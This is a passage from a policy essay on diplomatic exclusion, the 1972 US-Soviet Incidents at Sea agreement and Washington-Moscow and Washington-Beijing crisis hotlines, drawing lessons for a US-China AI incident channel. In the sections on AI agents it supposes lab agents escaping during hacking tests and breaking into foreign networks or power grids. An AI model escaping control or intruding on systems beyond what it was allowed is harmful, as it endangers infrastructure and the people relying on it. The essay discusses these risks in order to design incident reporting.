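The Wolf Amendment, which has barred NASA from most bilateral dealings with China since 2011, contains no demand that Beijing could meet. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, objected to Chinese spying and human rights abuses. To make an exception, NASA must consult the FBI and then certify that the contact carries no risk of leaking technology and involves no official whom Washington has linked to human rights abuses. It must also tell Congress 30 days ahead.

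Nobody has shown that the law changed China's conduct on either point. China completed its own space station in late 2022. It had planned one since 1992, long before the law existed, so exclusion from the International Space Station at most made the project more urgent.

In practice, the law also excluded more people than its text required. In 2013, organisers of a conference on distant planets at a NASA centre in California turned away Chinese researchers, and several American astronomers said they would boycott the meeting. Wolf pointed out that his law covered only bilateral dealings, and NASA reversed the decision. Officials who fear breaking such a law tend to avoid even the contact it allows, and they would probably do the same under a similar law for AI.

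The risk of collisions between spacecraft made total silence impractical. In early 2021, NASA and the Chinese space agency exchanged data on their spacecraft at Mars to avoid a collision, after a Chinese probe entered orbit there. In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to move to avoid satellites belonging to the American company SpaceX. The United States answered that the risk had been too low to justify a warning. Neither government was using a routine civilian channel to settle such questions before a manoeuvre. In October 2025, a NASA official told a conference in Sydney that the Chinese space agency had contacted NASA about a possible collision, suggested that the Americans hold still and offered to move its own satellite. He said this had never happened before.

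The message had taken fourteen years to come. It concerned two objects whose paths anyone with a radar can check, so it was much easier to send and to believe than a report about an AI agent would be. It does suggest that safety messages can be sent despite a legal bar if someone is willing to send them. But a 30-day notice period is useless when operators may have only a few days' warning of a close approach, and an escaped AI agent would leave even less time.

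### Beijing as the punisher

China has used the same method against Washington. On 5 August 2022, three days after Pelosi landed in Taipei, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation in five other areas, such as drug control and climate change. It wanted senior American politicians to stay away from Taiwan.

American politicians kept visiting Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi's trip in August 2022. A group led by Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, arrived in Taipei within two weeks. Pelosi's successor as Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met the Taiwanese president in California in April 2023 instead of going to Taiwan, and Beijing could count that as a partial success. But after Pelosi's visit China had fired missiles over and around the island as well as cancelling meetings with American officials, and the missiles probably worried Taipei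 more.

Beijing won one concession from the suspension, on drugs. In 2020 the US Commerce Department had put a Chinese police forensic institute on a trade blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang. China said the listing hindered cooperation against fentanyl, the opioid behind most American overdose deaths. In November 2023 Washington took the institute off the list, and cooperation resumed. This is the best example in the five cases of exclusion changing a government's conduct. The demand was specific, one department could meet it in a day, and Washington badly wanted the cooperation Beijing was withholding.

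Beijing's July 2024 suspension of arms control consultations achieved less. Beijing wanted Washington to stop selling weapons to Taiwan, but Washington continued, and in December 2025 it announced a package worth about $11 billion. The consultations had met only once, in November 2023, and Americans had complained that the Chinese side said little, so Washington expected little from further talks. Beijing also gave up little by suspending them. Four months later, Xi still agreed with Biden in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons, which is itself an arms control issue.

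### Do excluded states build their own forums?

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. The organisation has since opened in the city. Critics of exclusion can argue that keeping China out of Western arrangements predictably led to its creation.

The timeline only partly supports that argument. Before Li made his proposal, China had attended the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, but it had been excluded from narrower groups such as the G7's work on AI and the network of safety institutes. Beijing also presents the organisation as a way to give poorer countries access to AI, a cause that would attract members even if every Western forum had invited China. Exclusion gave Beijing a grievance to use in recruiting members, but it was probably not the main reason for creating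 the organisation.

Russia is a clearer case because it had been excluded more completely. In December 2024 Putin announced an international alliance of AI associations from the BRICS group of emerging economies and other countries. Russia's weakness in AI hampers the alliance, as it does the country's other efforts in the field. A state can build a forum that others want to join only if it has something to offer them, and China has far more to offer than Russia.

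Countries shut out of international bodies have sometimes worked with each other instead. German scientists excluded from Western congresses in the 1920s turned to the Soviet Union, which was also isolated, and the two countries sent a joint expedition to the Pamir mountains in 1928. In West Africa, the regional bloc ECOWAS suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after their armies seized power. The three governments formed their own alliance in 2023 and left ECOWAS in January 2025.

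States have left international organisations 488 times since 1914, through withdrawal or suspension, and withdrawals are often temporary, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), a policy brief by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) finds that other governments become less likely to sign treaties with states that withdraw or to elect them to the UN Security Council, although the material costs are small on average.

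Once a rival forum exists, excluding a state is less effective because it has somewhere else to go, just as a trade ban hurts a country less once it has found other buyers. But the Shanghai organisation can replace only some of what a Western forum provides. It can write standards and train officials from member countries, but it can't tell Beijing what an American laboratory's agent is doing inside a Chinese power grid. Nor can a meeting of Western allies tell Washington what a Chinese laboratory's agent is doing. Rival forums therefore do much more to weaken the threat of exclusion from summits than to replace a channel for discussing incidents.

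### Signals and warnings to others

Most of these punishments failed to change the target's conduct, but their supporters often had other aims. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO's ministers could hardly have continued joint training with Russian officers, because their own voters, Poland and the Baltic states would have objected. By suspending cooperation, the ministers showed all of them that the alliance took the annexation seriously, and they achieved that as soon as they announced the suspension.

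A signal is more convincing when sending it hurts the sender. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that governments communicate norms powerfully when they back condemnation with measures that also hurt their own people. This is a problem for partial exclusion, which aims to withdraw only contacts that the punishing government can do without. Everyone knows that a government loses little by cancelling a dinner. Closing a safety channel that Washington values would send a much stronger message because Washington would be worse off without it.

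A government that wants to show resolve by accepting losses can do so without excluding anyone from safety talks, however. American chip controls take sales away from Nvidia, one of the country's most valuable companies, and Beijing has clearly noticed them. They also leave both governments able to report an accident to each other.

Deterring other governments is the hardest aim to assess, because an invasion that a government decided against leaves no evidence. West Africa offers an unusually direct test, since ECOWAS applied the same penalty to a series of coups. It suspended Mali after coups in August 2020 and May 2021, Guinea after one in September 2021, Burkina Faso after one in January 2022 and Niger after one in July 2023. It also imposed heavy economic sanctions on Mali and Niger. These penalties may have deterred some officers elsewhere, but those who took power in Guinea, Burkina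 Faso and Niger had seen neighbouring countries suspended and judged that power was worth more than a seat in ECOWAS.

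## Can a safety agreement survive a hostile relationship? The Incidents at Sea record

Cutting off a rival rarely wins the concession sought, so the decision depends heavily on how valuable the contact is. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet (later Russian) navies has one of the longest records of any safety arrangement between enemies. Soviet forces gave the United States strong reasons to abandon it in 1980, 1983 and 1985.

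### Collisions in the Sea of Japan

In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker manoeuvred to stop Soviet warships from disrupting flights off the aircraft carrier USS Hornet. American and Soviet ships collided on two consecutive days. The collisions caused only dents and broken guardrails, according to *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010), a study for the US Naval War College. But Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said that future orders to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet Navy, replied that it was not hard to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

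A year later a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing its whole crew. Ships on both sides also shouldered each other, aimed guns in mock attacks and shone searchlights at each other's bridges.

Gorshkov was turning a coastal force into an ocean-going fleet, and many of his captains were young and had little practice manoeuvring close to other ships. The Soviet government apparently feared that one of them might start a fight with the United States, according to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, David Winkler's standard history of the agreement.

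Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* describes how naval staffs negotiated in two nine-day sessions with little political attention. Their deadline was President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972. The Soviets dropped their demand for fixed minimum distances on the understanding that they could raise it again. They later did so, and a Russian parliamentary committee chairman was still complaining about the omission in 2016.

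### How the agreement works

Most of the rules cover things a captain or pilot can see and control. Ships must keep well clear of each other and not obstruct the other side's formations. A ship shadowing another must not endanger or embarrass it. Crews may not stage mock attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must take care near ships, especially carriers launching or recovering aircraft, and may not perform aerobatics over them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

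Each navy also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. Crews who share no language can use a code. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2008 US Navy instruction in which "UY2" means a ship is preparing to conduct missile exercises and "ZL3" means it received a signal but did not understand it.

If a captain reports a violation, his navy documents it and, if it seems serious enough, raises it with the other navy's attaché, the officer who represents that navy in the capital. The two navies then discuss the year's complaints at an annual review, which alternates between Washington and Moscow. Naval officers run the review, including some who might have to enforce the rules at sea, and the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers this one reason for its success.

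The navies kept the reviews private. The American naval staff had a stamp that marked papers for American and Soviet eyes only, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him. The admiral probably would not have said this in front of journalists.

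The Americans also tried not to use the meetings for spying. Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first review in 1973, told its members to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets". Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* recounts that when the Soviet delegation's luggage failed to arrive, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was. Weinel told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of his stay telling people how honest Weinel was.

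The agreement contains no penalties and puts no limits on either fleet. A navy can ignore a complaint, but the other navy may then ignore its next one.

### From 100 incidents a year to 40

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. He opposed a similar agreement with China, so he had little reason to exaggerate the success of this one. But for these figures he cites a 2009 article, not a naval count. Its author, Eric McVadon, was a retired American rear admiral who wanted an agreement with China. Both numbers are suspiciously round, and Pedrozo does not say what counted as an incident.

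Navies find these incidents hard to count even with a formal procedure. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told its commands that they were underreporting incidents with Russia. The agreement's reporting duty should have increased the number of incidents recorded, so a fall in that number is more believable. But captains may have stopped reporting incidents that they could now settle by signal.

Officials who saw the reports do agree that incidents declined. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, who was hostile to the Soviet Union, said in 1985 that they were far less frequent than before the agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

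Better relations may explain part of the agreement's apparent success, but they cannot explain all of it. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed nearly a dozen agreements at the same summit, and the two governments may have ordered less harassment because they were on better terms. Yet in October 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. Lehman also made his comment years after the thaw had ended.

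The end of the Vietnam War is harder to rule out as a cause of the decline. Richard Moss, a historian at the Naval War College, wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute that the war had helped bring the two fleets close together. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, in the middle of the two years in question, and fewer encounters would have meant fewer incidents under any rules. Soviet captains were also gaining experience, though that would presumably have reduced collisions more gradually. New international rules for preventing collisions came into force only in 1977, too late to explain the early decline.

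There is therefore good evidence of a real improvement, but poor evidence that the agreement caused a 60 per cent cut. Almost all of the evidence also comes from American sources. McKinney points out that Winkler interviewed or wrote to nearly every important American participant but used virtually no Russian sources. Soviet officers may have kept a very different list of who had broken the rules.

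### The Harlan County, 1980

In the spring of 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the landing ship USS Harlan County to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises. The Americans counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Two more followed on 20 and 26 April.

The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Pentagon officials had already thought about postponing it because of Afghanistan, or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the navy, now considered a delay as well. On 29 April Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley recommended that the Pentagon approve a ninety-day postponement if Hayward wanted one.

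M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected to postponing the review. He argued that Moscow might call the delay a breach of the agreement and insist on renegotiating it. The review was also where the Americans could seek redress for violations, and they had eight to raise. Cifrino won, and two weeks later the delegation was in Moscow discussing the Harlan County.

The Americans showed their displeasure in other ways, cutting the visit from ten days to five and refusing the usual excursion outside the capital. They still attended a dinner given by a senior Soviet admiral, and the American ambassador gave a reception in return. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

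The Reagan administration kept the reduced format. The visiting Soviets had toured New York and Newport in 1979; in 1981 their hosts took them to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in suburban Virginia. But the talks stayed cordial. According to Lehman, when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American pilots approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures.

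### The search for KAL 007, 1983

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet ships then obstructed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage.

The US Navy protested through the agreement's procedure. Foley, who had been ready to postpone the 1980 review, by then commanded the Pacific Fleet. He summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets stopped. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found them very conciliatory at the 1984 review, where they openly discussed their conduct in the Sea of Japan.

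This is the clearest example of the agreement changing behaviour in a crisis, but it rests on what American officers remembered. The Soviets may also have had another reason to stop obstructing the search. Their divers secretly recovered the airliner's flight recorders in October 1983, which would have left them with less to gain from obstruction. Moscow did not admit to having the recorders until 1992, so it was still hiding the best evidence of what had happened to the airliner when Soviet admirals spoke frankly in 1984 about how their ships had behaved.

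### Weinberger's snub, 1985

On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American army officer. Moscow neither apologised nor offered compensation. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, decided that the naval review due in Washington that spring would include no social events, and the Soviets pulled out. He made the decision over the navy's protests and without consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to a Los Angeles Times editorial of the time, *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*.

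The U.S. Naval Institute article attributes the review's postponement to Weinberger. The editorial's account, in which the Soviets withdrew, is probably more accurate because it was published only two weeks after the talks should have started. The two navies met in November, six months late and in the same month as Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's first summit. The improvement in relations may have done more to restore the review than anything the navies did.

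The delay seems to have done little harm. The rules remained in force, the attaché channel stayed open, and there is no sign that the missed meeting led to an accident. Weinberger's gesture didn't achieve much either. The Soviet defence minister didn't express regret over Nicholson until 1988.

### Why Moscow accepted one downgrade and not the other

| | 1980 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Afghanistan | The killing of Major Nicholson |
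| Host | Moscow | Washington |
| What the Americans cut | Half the visit and the excursion | All social events |
| What they kept | Working sessions, a dinner and a reception | Working sessions |
| Reason they gave | The downturn in relations | None officially |
| Soviet response | Annoyance | Withdrawal |

The Soviet Navy cared about the hospitality because it conferred status. In an April 1981 memo, held in the Reagan Library's *Navy* folder, a White House official passed on the view of Dennis Blair, who had followed the talks for years. Blair thought the Soviets valued the talks more than the Americans did, as a "membership badge in the superpower navy club". Pedrozo did not want to give China such status, but for Soviet admirals it was a reason to attend and to take complaints seriously.

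On this view, the 1980 review still honoured the Soviets, though less than a full programme would have. They sat opposite the US Navy and had a dinner. In 1985 they would have flown to Washington only for the negotiations, without an official explanation. Location alone can't account for the difference, because they had accepted the reduced programme in Washington in 1981.

Moscow also depended less on the naval review than it had after invading Afghanistan, when the Americans froze many of their contacts with the Soviet Union and left the review as one of the few remaining. By spring 1985 the two governments had resumed nuclear arms talks in Geneva, so Gorbachev could miss a naval meeting without losing contact with Washington. He had been in power for only a few weeks and may also have been unwilling to begin his leadership by accepting a snub.

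Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Of the possible causes, however, a government can control only whether it cuts everything and whether it explains why. Weinberger could easily have kept one dinner and told Moscow privately why he was cancelling the rest.

### Ramming in the Black Sea

On 12 February 1988, two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships USS Caron and USS Yorktown off Crimea. The Americans were asserting a right of innocent passage, the right of foreign warships to pass peacefully without asking permission, through waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The crews on both sides were carrying out their governments' policy. The Incidents at Sea agreement covered only the high seas, and its rules could not have prevented a collision that one government had ordered.

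At the annual review four months later, a Soviet admiral called the American operations needlessly provocative. Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American side, agreed and advised Washington to back off. In September 1989 the two governments published a joint statement that recognised the right of innocent passage for all warships. In return, according to McKinney, Washington tacitly accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate the right off Crimea.

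Griffiths gives the review some of the credit, because admirals could exchange information that diplomats would not have obtained. Gorbachev's wider wish for better relations must have mattered too. The agreement failed to prevent the collision, but it then helped to settle the dispute behind it, which was more than its negotiators had intended.

### The Chinese version

The United States and China set up their own maritime consultations in January 1998. The Americans avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it recalled the Cold War. They also left out the signalling system that American and Soviet captains had used.

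On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft about seventy miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days. Griffiths argues that an agreement closer to the American-Soviet one might have helped. The two crews had no agreed radio frequency, and the Americans could not understand the Chinese pilot's hand signals. Their headquarters could not pass urgent messages to each other, and the two sides had no tradition of privately reviewing the facts after an incident.

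Washington and Beijing later filled many of these gaps. In 2014 they agreed on a set of signals and on rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on aiming guns and fire-control radar. Rules for aircraft followed in 2015. But in June 2023 a Chinese warship crossed the bow of the destroyer USS Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait at 150 yards or less, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy. By then China had agreed to most of the rules the Soviets had accepted, so bad drafting can't be the main problem.

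Pedrozo's explanation is that Washington and Moscow agreed about who could sail where. Both wanted their warships and spy ships to move freely, so they needed rules only for doing so safely. China objects to American surveillance itself within 200 nautical miles of its coast, so it has little interest in making that surveillance safer, and a frightening encounter may serve its purpose. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Pacific, said he believed Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive.

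The U.S. Naval Institute article adds that publicity has made candour harder. Navies now often learn of an alleged offence through social media, and a Chinese admiral is then unlikely to admit to bad flying. The article also suggests replacing the agreements between defence ministries with one between governments, which Beijing might find harder to suspend. That seems optimistic, because the 1972 agreement was between governments and Moscow still walked away from the 1985 review.

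### After the invasion of Ukraine

The agreement with Russia outlived the Soviet Union, though sometimes several years passed between reviews. Congress barred U.S. military cooperation with Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft flew within about thirty feet of the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, the kind of behaviour the agreement was supposed to prevent. The two navies still held a review in Moscow that June, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, and Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that both countries had agreed to uphold the agreement.

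The most recent review on public record seems to be the one held on 25 May 2021, which the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) describes. The United States halted contact between the two militaries shortly before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and did not agree to restore high-level dialogue until 5 February 2026, as Reuters' *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks* (2026) reported.

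Neither country has publicly renounced the agreement, and the US Navy was still telling its crews in 2022 to report violations within fifteen days. But in March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, forcing the Americans to bring it down in the water. Cifrino would have seen this as an ideal case for a review. If the reviews have indeed stopped, the agreement has held up much worse during the war in Ukraine than it did during the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

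### Ships and AI agents

Cifrino's argument applies directly to AI. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American network and Washington cancelled the AI dialogue in protest, Washington would lose the meeting where it could demand an explanation. A fixed schedule makes cancellation less likely. The navies were bound to meet every year, so anyone who wanted to skip a review had to propose it and defend the proposal against people like Cifrino. The September 2026 texts on AI set a date for only one session.

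An AI agreement could also borrow the naval agreement's provision for advance notice. A company about to test an agent's hacking skills could register the addresses of the servers involved, without describing the model. If the agent escaped, a foreign electric utility could compare the addresses with its own logs and know whom to call. But a rival's spies would learn where to look for the model, so a neutral party might have to hold the list until an incident occurred.

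Other parts of the agreement depend on ships being few and easy to see. When two ships collided in the Sea of Japan, both crews knew immediately, and each knew whose ship it had hit. Navies struggle to report all their incidents even when the other ship is in plain view. An AI agent can enter a network without its owner or its victim noticing, and hundreds of agents can take part in a single break-in, as they did at Hugging Face.

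The 1972 agreement has no rules for encounters between submerged submarines, the naval situation that most resembles this, and Smith attributes the omission to American insistence. Submarines kept colliding. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, USS Baton Rouge hit a Russian submarine off Murmansk. Washington and Beijing would surely make a similar exception for their intelligence agencies' AI tools. An agreement could then cover accidents at companies, but a government that found an unexplained AI agent would have to wonder whether it was one of the exempt intelligence tools.

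AI also has no counterpart to the two navies. Griffiths describes seafarers as a profession with a shared culture across borders, which let admirals discuss ship handling without first settling their governments' quarrels. American and Chinese AI researchers read the same papers, but they work for competing companies, and the officials in the dialogue mostly come from finance and foreign affairs. The closest match is probably the national computer emergency response teams, which warn each other about malicious software. They know how to examine an intrusion, and some already have foreign contacts.

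However, those teams don't command anyone. When the Soviet Navy accepted a complaint, its admirals could order every ship to stop the conduct. An American official who accepted a Chinese complaint about an AI company would need a law, a contract or a cooperative chief executive to change anything. Without one of these, the review would lead to apologies but not to safer tests.

The navies also both had complaints to exchange, and each gave something up. But most of the publicly known AI accidents of 2026 involved American companies, so the Americans might do nearly all the explaining at the first few AI reviews. Congress would not tolerate that for long. China could make the exchange more balanced by reporting failures in its own laboratories, including minor ones that hurt nobody abroad.

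Finally, the two navies had regular practice. Even 40 incidents a year gave officers many chances to use the attaché channel and to compare the other side's account with what their own crews had seen. No American AI agent is publicly known to have accidentally broken into a Chinese system, or the reverse, so an AI incident channel might go unused for years before its first serious message. Drills with invented incidents would give the duty officers some practice and show each government whether the other responds.

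## Are crisis lines answered when they are needed?

In the break-even comparison, the case for keeping an incident channel depended heavily on the chance that the rival would answer. Moscow usually answered American messages on its crisis lines, although some of its messages were threatening. Beijing has often refused to answer, and the AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 is with Beijing.

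### A teletype in the Pentagon

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev bargained through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that at one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between enemies, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of Parade magazine, suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that the American and Soviet governments made formal proposals in the first half of 1962, but that talks stalled until the crisis showed why a line was needed. The two governments signed an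 agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow used teletypes, which print typed messages at the other end, instead of telephones. Its designers feared that phone calls would encourage hasty decisions and emotional outbursts, and that interpreters would make mistakes. Typed messages gave each leader time to read and think before replying. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup if the cable failed (Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes both circuits).

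Operators tested the line every hour, but for almost four years the leaders sent little over it except New Year's greetings, according to The Liberty Incident, a website about a 1967 attack on an American ship. When Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, learned in June 1967 that the American terminal was in the Pentagon, he had the line extended to the White House.

### Twenty messages in six days

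Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan on 5 June 1967. Moscow armed Egypt and Syria while Washington backed Israel, so each had reason to fear that its allies would drag it into a fight with the other. Yet neither used the hotline during the three weeks of rising tension before the war. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the line's first substantive message a few hours after the fighting began, according to the U.S. State Department's *217. Editorial Note*. Lyndon Johnson replied about an hour later. By 10 June the two governments had exchanged 20 messages.

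The exchange of 8 June best shows the value of a hotline. Israeli forces had attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, killing 34 people, and American aircraft were heading to the ship. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for an attack on Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why. Kosygin passed the explanation to Egypt and told Johnson that he had.

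Two days earlier, Johnson had used the line to complain about Soviet media reports that American aircraft were fighting for Israel. American diplomats had already complained through normal channels, with little effect. This time Moscow questioned its own ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that no American aircraft were involved, and the Soviet media dropped the charge. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, so American diplomats kept rebutting an accusation Moscow knew was false.

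On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin warned of a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe" and said that Moscow might take military action. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast but made no counter-threat in his replies. He told Kosygin that Israel was about to stop and asked him to put pressure on Syria. They exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon mainly credit the level-headed American reaction. Miller adds that Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop anyway.

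Leaders could also exchange messages on the line faster than their officials could gather information. On the morning of Kosygin's threat, a KGB officer in Washington had instructions to find out informally how the Americans would react if Soviet forces intervened. By the time he asked, over lunch, the leaders had settled the matter. If their exchange had gone badly, Moscow would have had to decide without his answer. An AI incident line could have a similar problem, because duty officers can exchange messages much faster than engineers can read an agent's logs.

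### Pressure over the hotline

The hotline carried another threat after Kosygin's. During the war between India and Pakistan in 1971, Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, sent Moscow a hotline message "to keep up the pressure", as he later wrote.

The two governments used the hotline again in October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, but the most alarming message of that war was not sent over it. On 24 October the Soviet ambassador telephoned Kissinger and read him a letter from Leonid Brezhnev, which warned that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce the ceasefire. Washington put its forces worldwide on a higher alert that night. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, still argue, based on the wars of 1967 and 1973, that the hotline helped keep crises stable because leaders treated it as a channel where they could trust each other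 more than usual.

President Jimmy Carter strained that trust. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) reports that he raised six matters with Brezhnev over the hotline between 1977 and 1980, none of them a crisis likely to end in nuclear war. The first was a proposal about arms talks. The Soviets replied by ordinary letter and privately asked him not to use the hotline that way again.

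In February 1979 China invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally, soon after its leader Deng Xiaoping had visited the United States. Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev that he had not colluded with Deng. His message reached Brezhnev quickly and called for restraint, but it failed because it left out this assurance, which Brezhnev needed most. Brezhnev replied by asking whether the timing of Deng's visit was "a simple coincidence".

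In September 1979 Carter demanded changes to a Soviet brigade in Cuba, although it had been there since 1962. Brezhnev replied that the Soviet training centre there would stay. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December, Carter demanded a prompt withdrawal in what he considered the toughest message of his presidency. Brezhnev privately cursed him but answered the same day, and Carter then said on American television that the answer was false.

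Brezhnev replied over the hotline on four of the six matters, within two days each time. He answered the arms proposal by letter, and Simon and Simon list no reply to Carter's messages about Poland in December 1980. They think Brezhnev tolerated the misuse because the line had only two users, so ignoring Carter would have destroyed it. Carter learned even from an angry reply that his message had arrived and what Moscow thought of it.

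### Forty notices a week

In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in the two capitals that exchange notices required by arms control agreements. The idea grew out of a 1982 proposal by three American senators, Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson. The centers opened in 1988. A State Department official runs the American one, with a senior military officer as deputy.

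Most of the centres' work is routine. A duty officer fills in a standard form to report, for example, that a missile test will take place between certain dates, and the other centre confirms receipt. Under New START, the treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in twelve years, or about 40 a week. Because messages are so frequent, staff will discover a broken link or an absent colleague within hours. They also learn what an ordinary message looks like, which makes an unusual one easier to spot.

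In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, so that either government could ask about suspicious activity that seemed to come from the other's territory. They also set up a voice line between senior cyber officials. The best-known use of the new arrangement came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, when the Obama administration warned Moscow through the centres not to interfere with the vote. The message was closer to a threat than an inquiry, and the Russian reply was reportedly noncommittal. American officials saw no cyberattack on the vote count, though Russia may never have planned one. The publication of emails stolen by Russian hackers continued until the election.

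The full-scale invasion of Ukraine reduced the traffic between the centres but did not stop it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and both sides then stopped sending most of the notices the treaty required. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes. A separate 1988 agreement still requires notice of long-range missile launches. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes the centres as still working around the clock.

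Two days in November 2024 show the difference between a line kept for emergencies and one in routine use. On 20 November the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the Russian and American presidents was not in use. The next day Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It warned Washington about half an hour beforehand through the risk reduction centres, although it said it had no obligation to do so for a missile of that range. The warning gave American radar operators who saw the launch some reason to think that it was not the start of a nuclear attack. Russia sent the warning while it was at war with a country that the United States was arming and while its leaders were making nuclear threats.

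### Calls to Beijing

The United States and China set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on a defence line in 2008. They added video to the defence line in 2015 and set up a cybercrime hotline in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes how American attempts at contact fared in five crises.

| Year | Crisis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin, China's leader, refuses Bill Clinton's call for several days |
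| 2001 | Chinese and American military aircraft collide near Hainan | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reassures his Chinese counterpart over the defence line |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, cannot reach their counterparts |
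| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Beijing refuses Austin's call |

Elmgren and Koh, who draw on some of the same history in their proposal for an AI incident channel, say that calls over the presidential hotline in 2001 went unanswered. Both accounts may be right, since the ambassador's call was separate. The defence line required 48 hours' notice and was not designed for emergencies.

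The Belgrade bombing most resembles the AI accidents people now worry about. The United States had damaged Chinese property and killed three Chinese citizens by mistake, and it wanted to explain. Many Chinese people believed the attack was deliberate, so an explanation was badly needed, but Jiang would not take the call. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, American officials who called Beijing to explain might also get no answer.

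The public record may also make crisis lines look less reliable than they are. Refused calls become news because American officials complain about them, whereas a call that quietly settles a problem may never become public. The 2020 call is known mainly because it caused a political row in Washington a year later.

### Why Beijing does not answer

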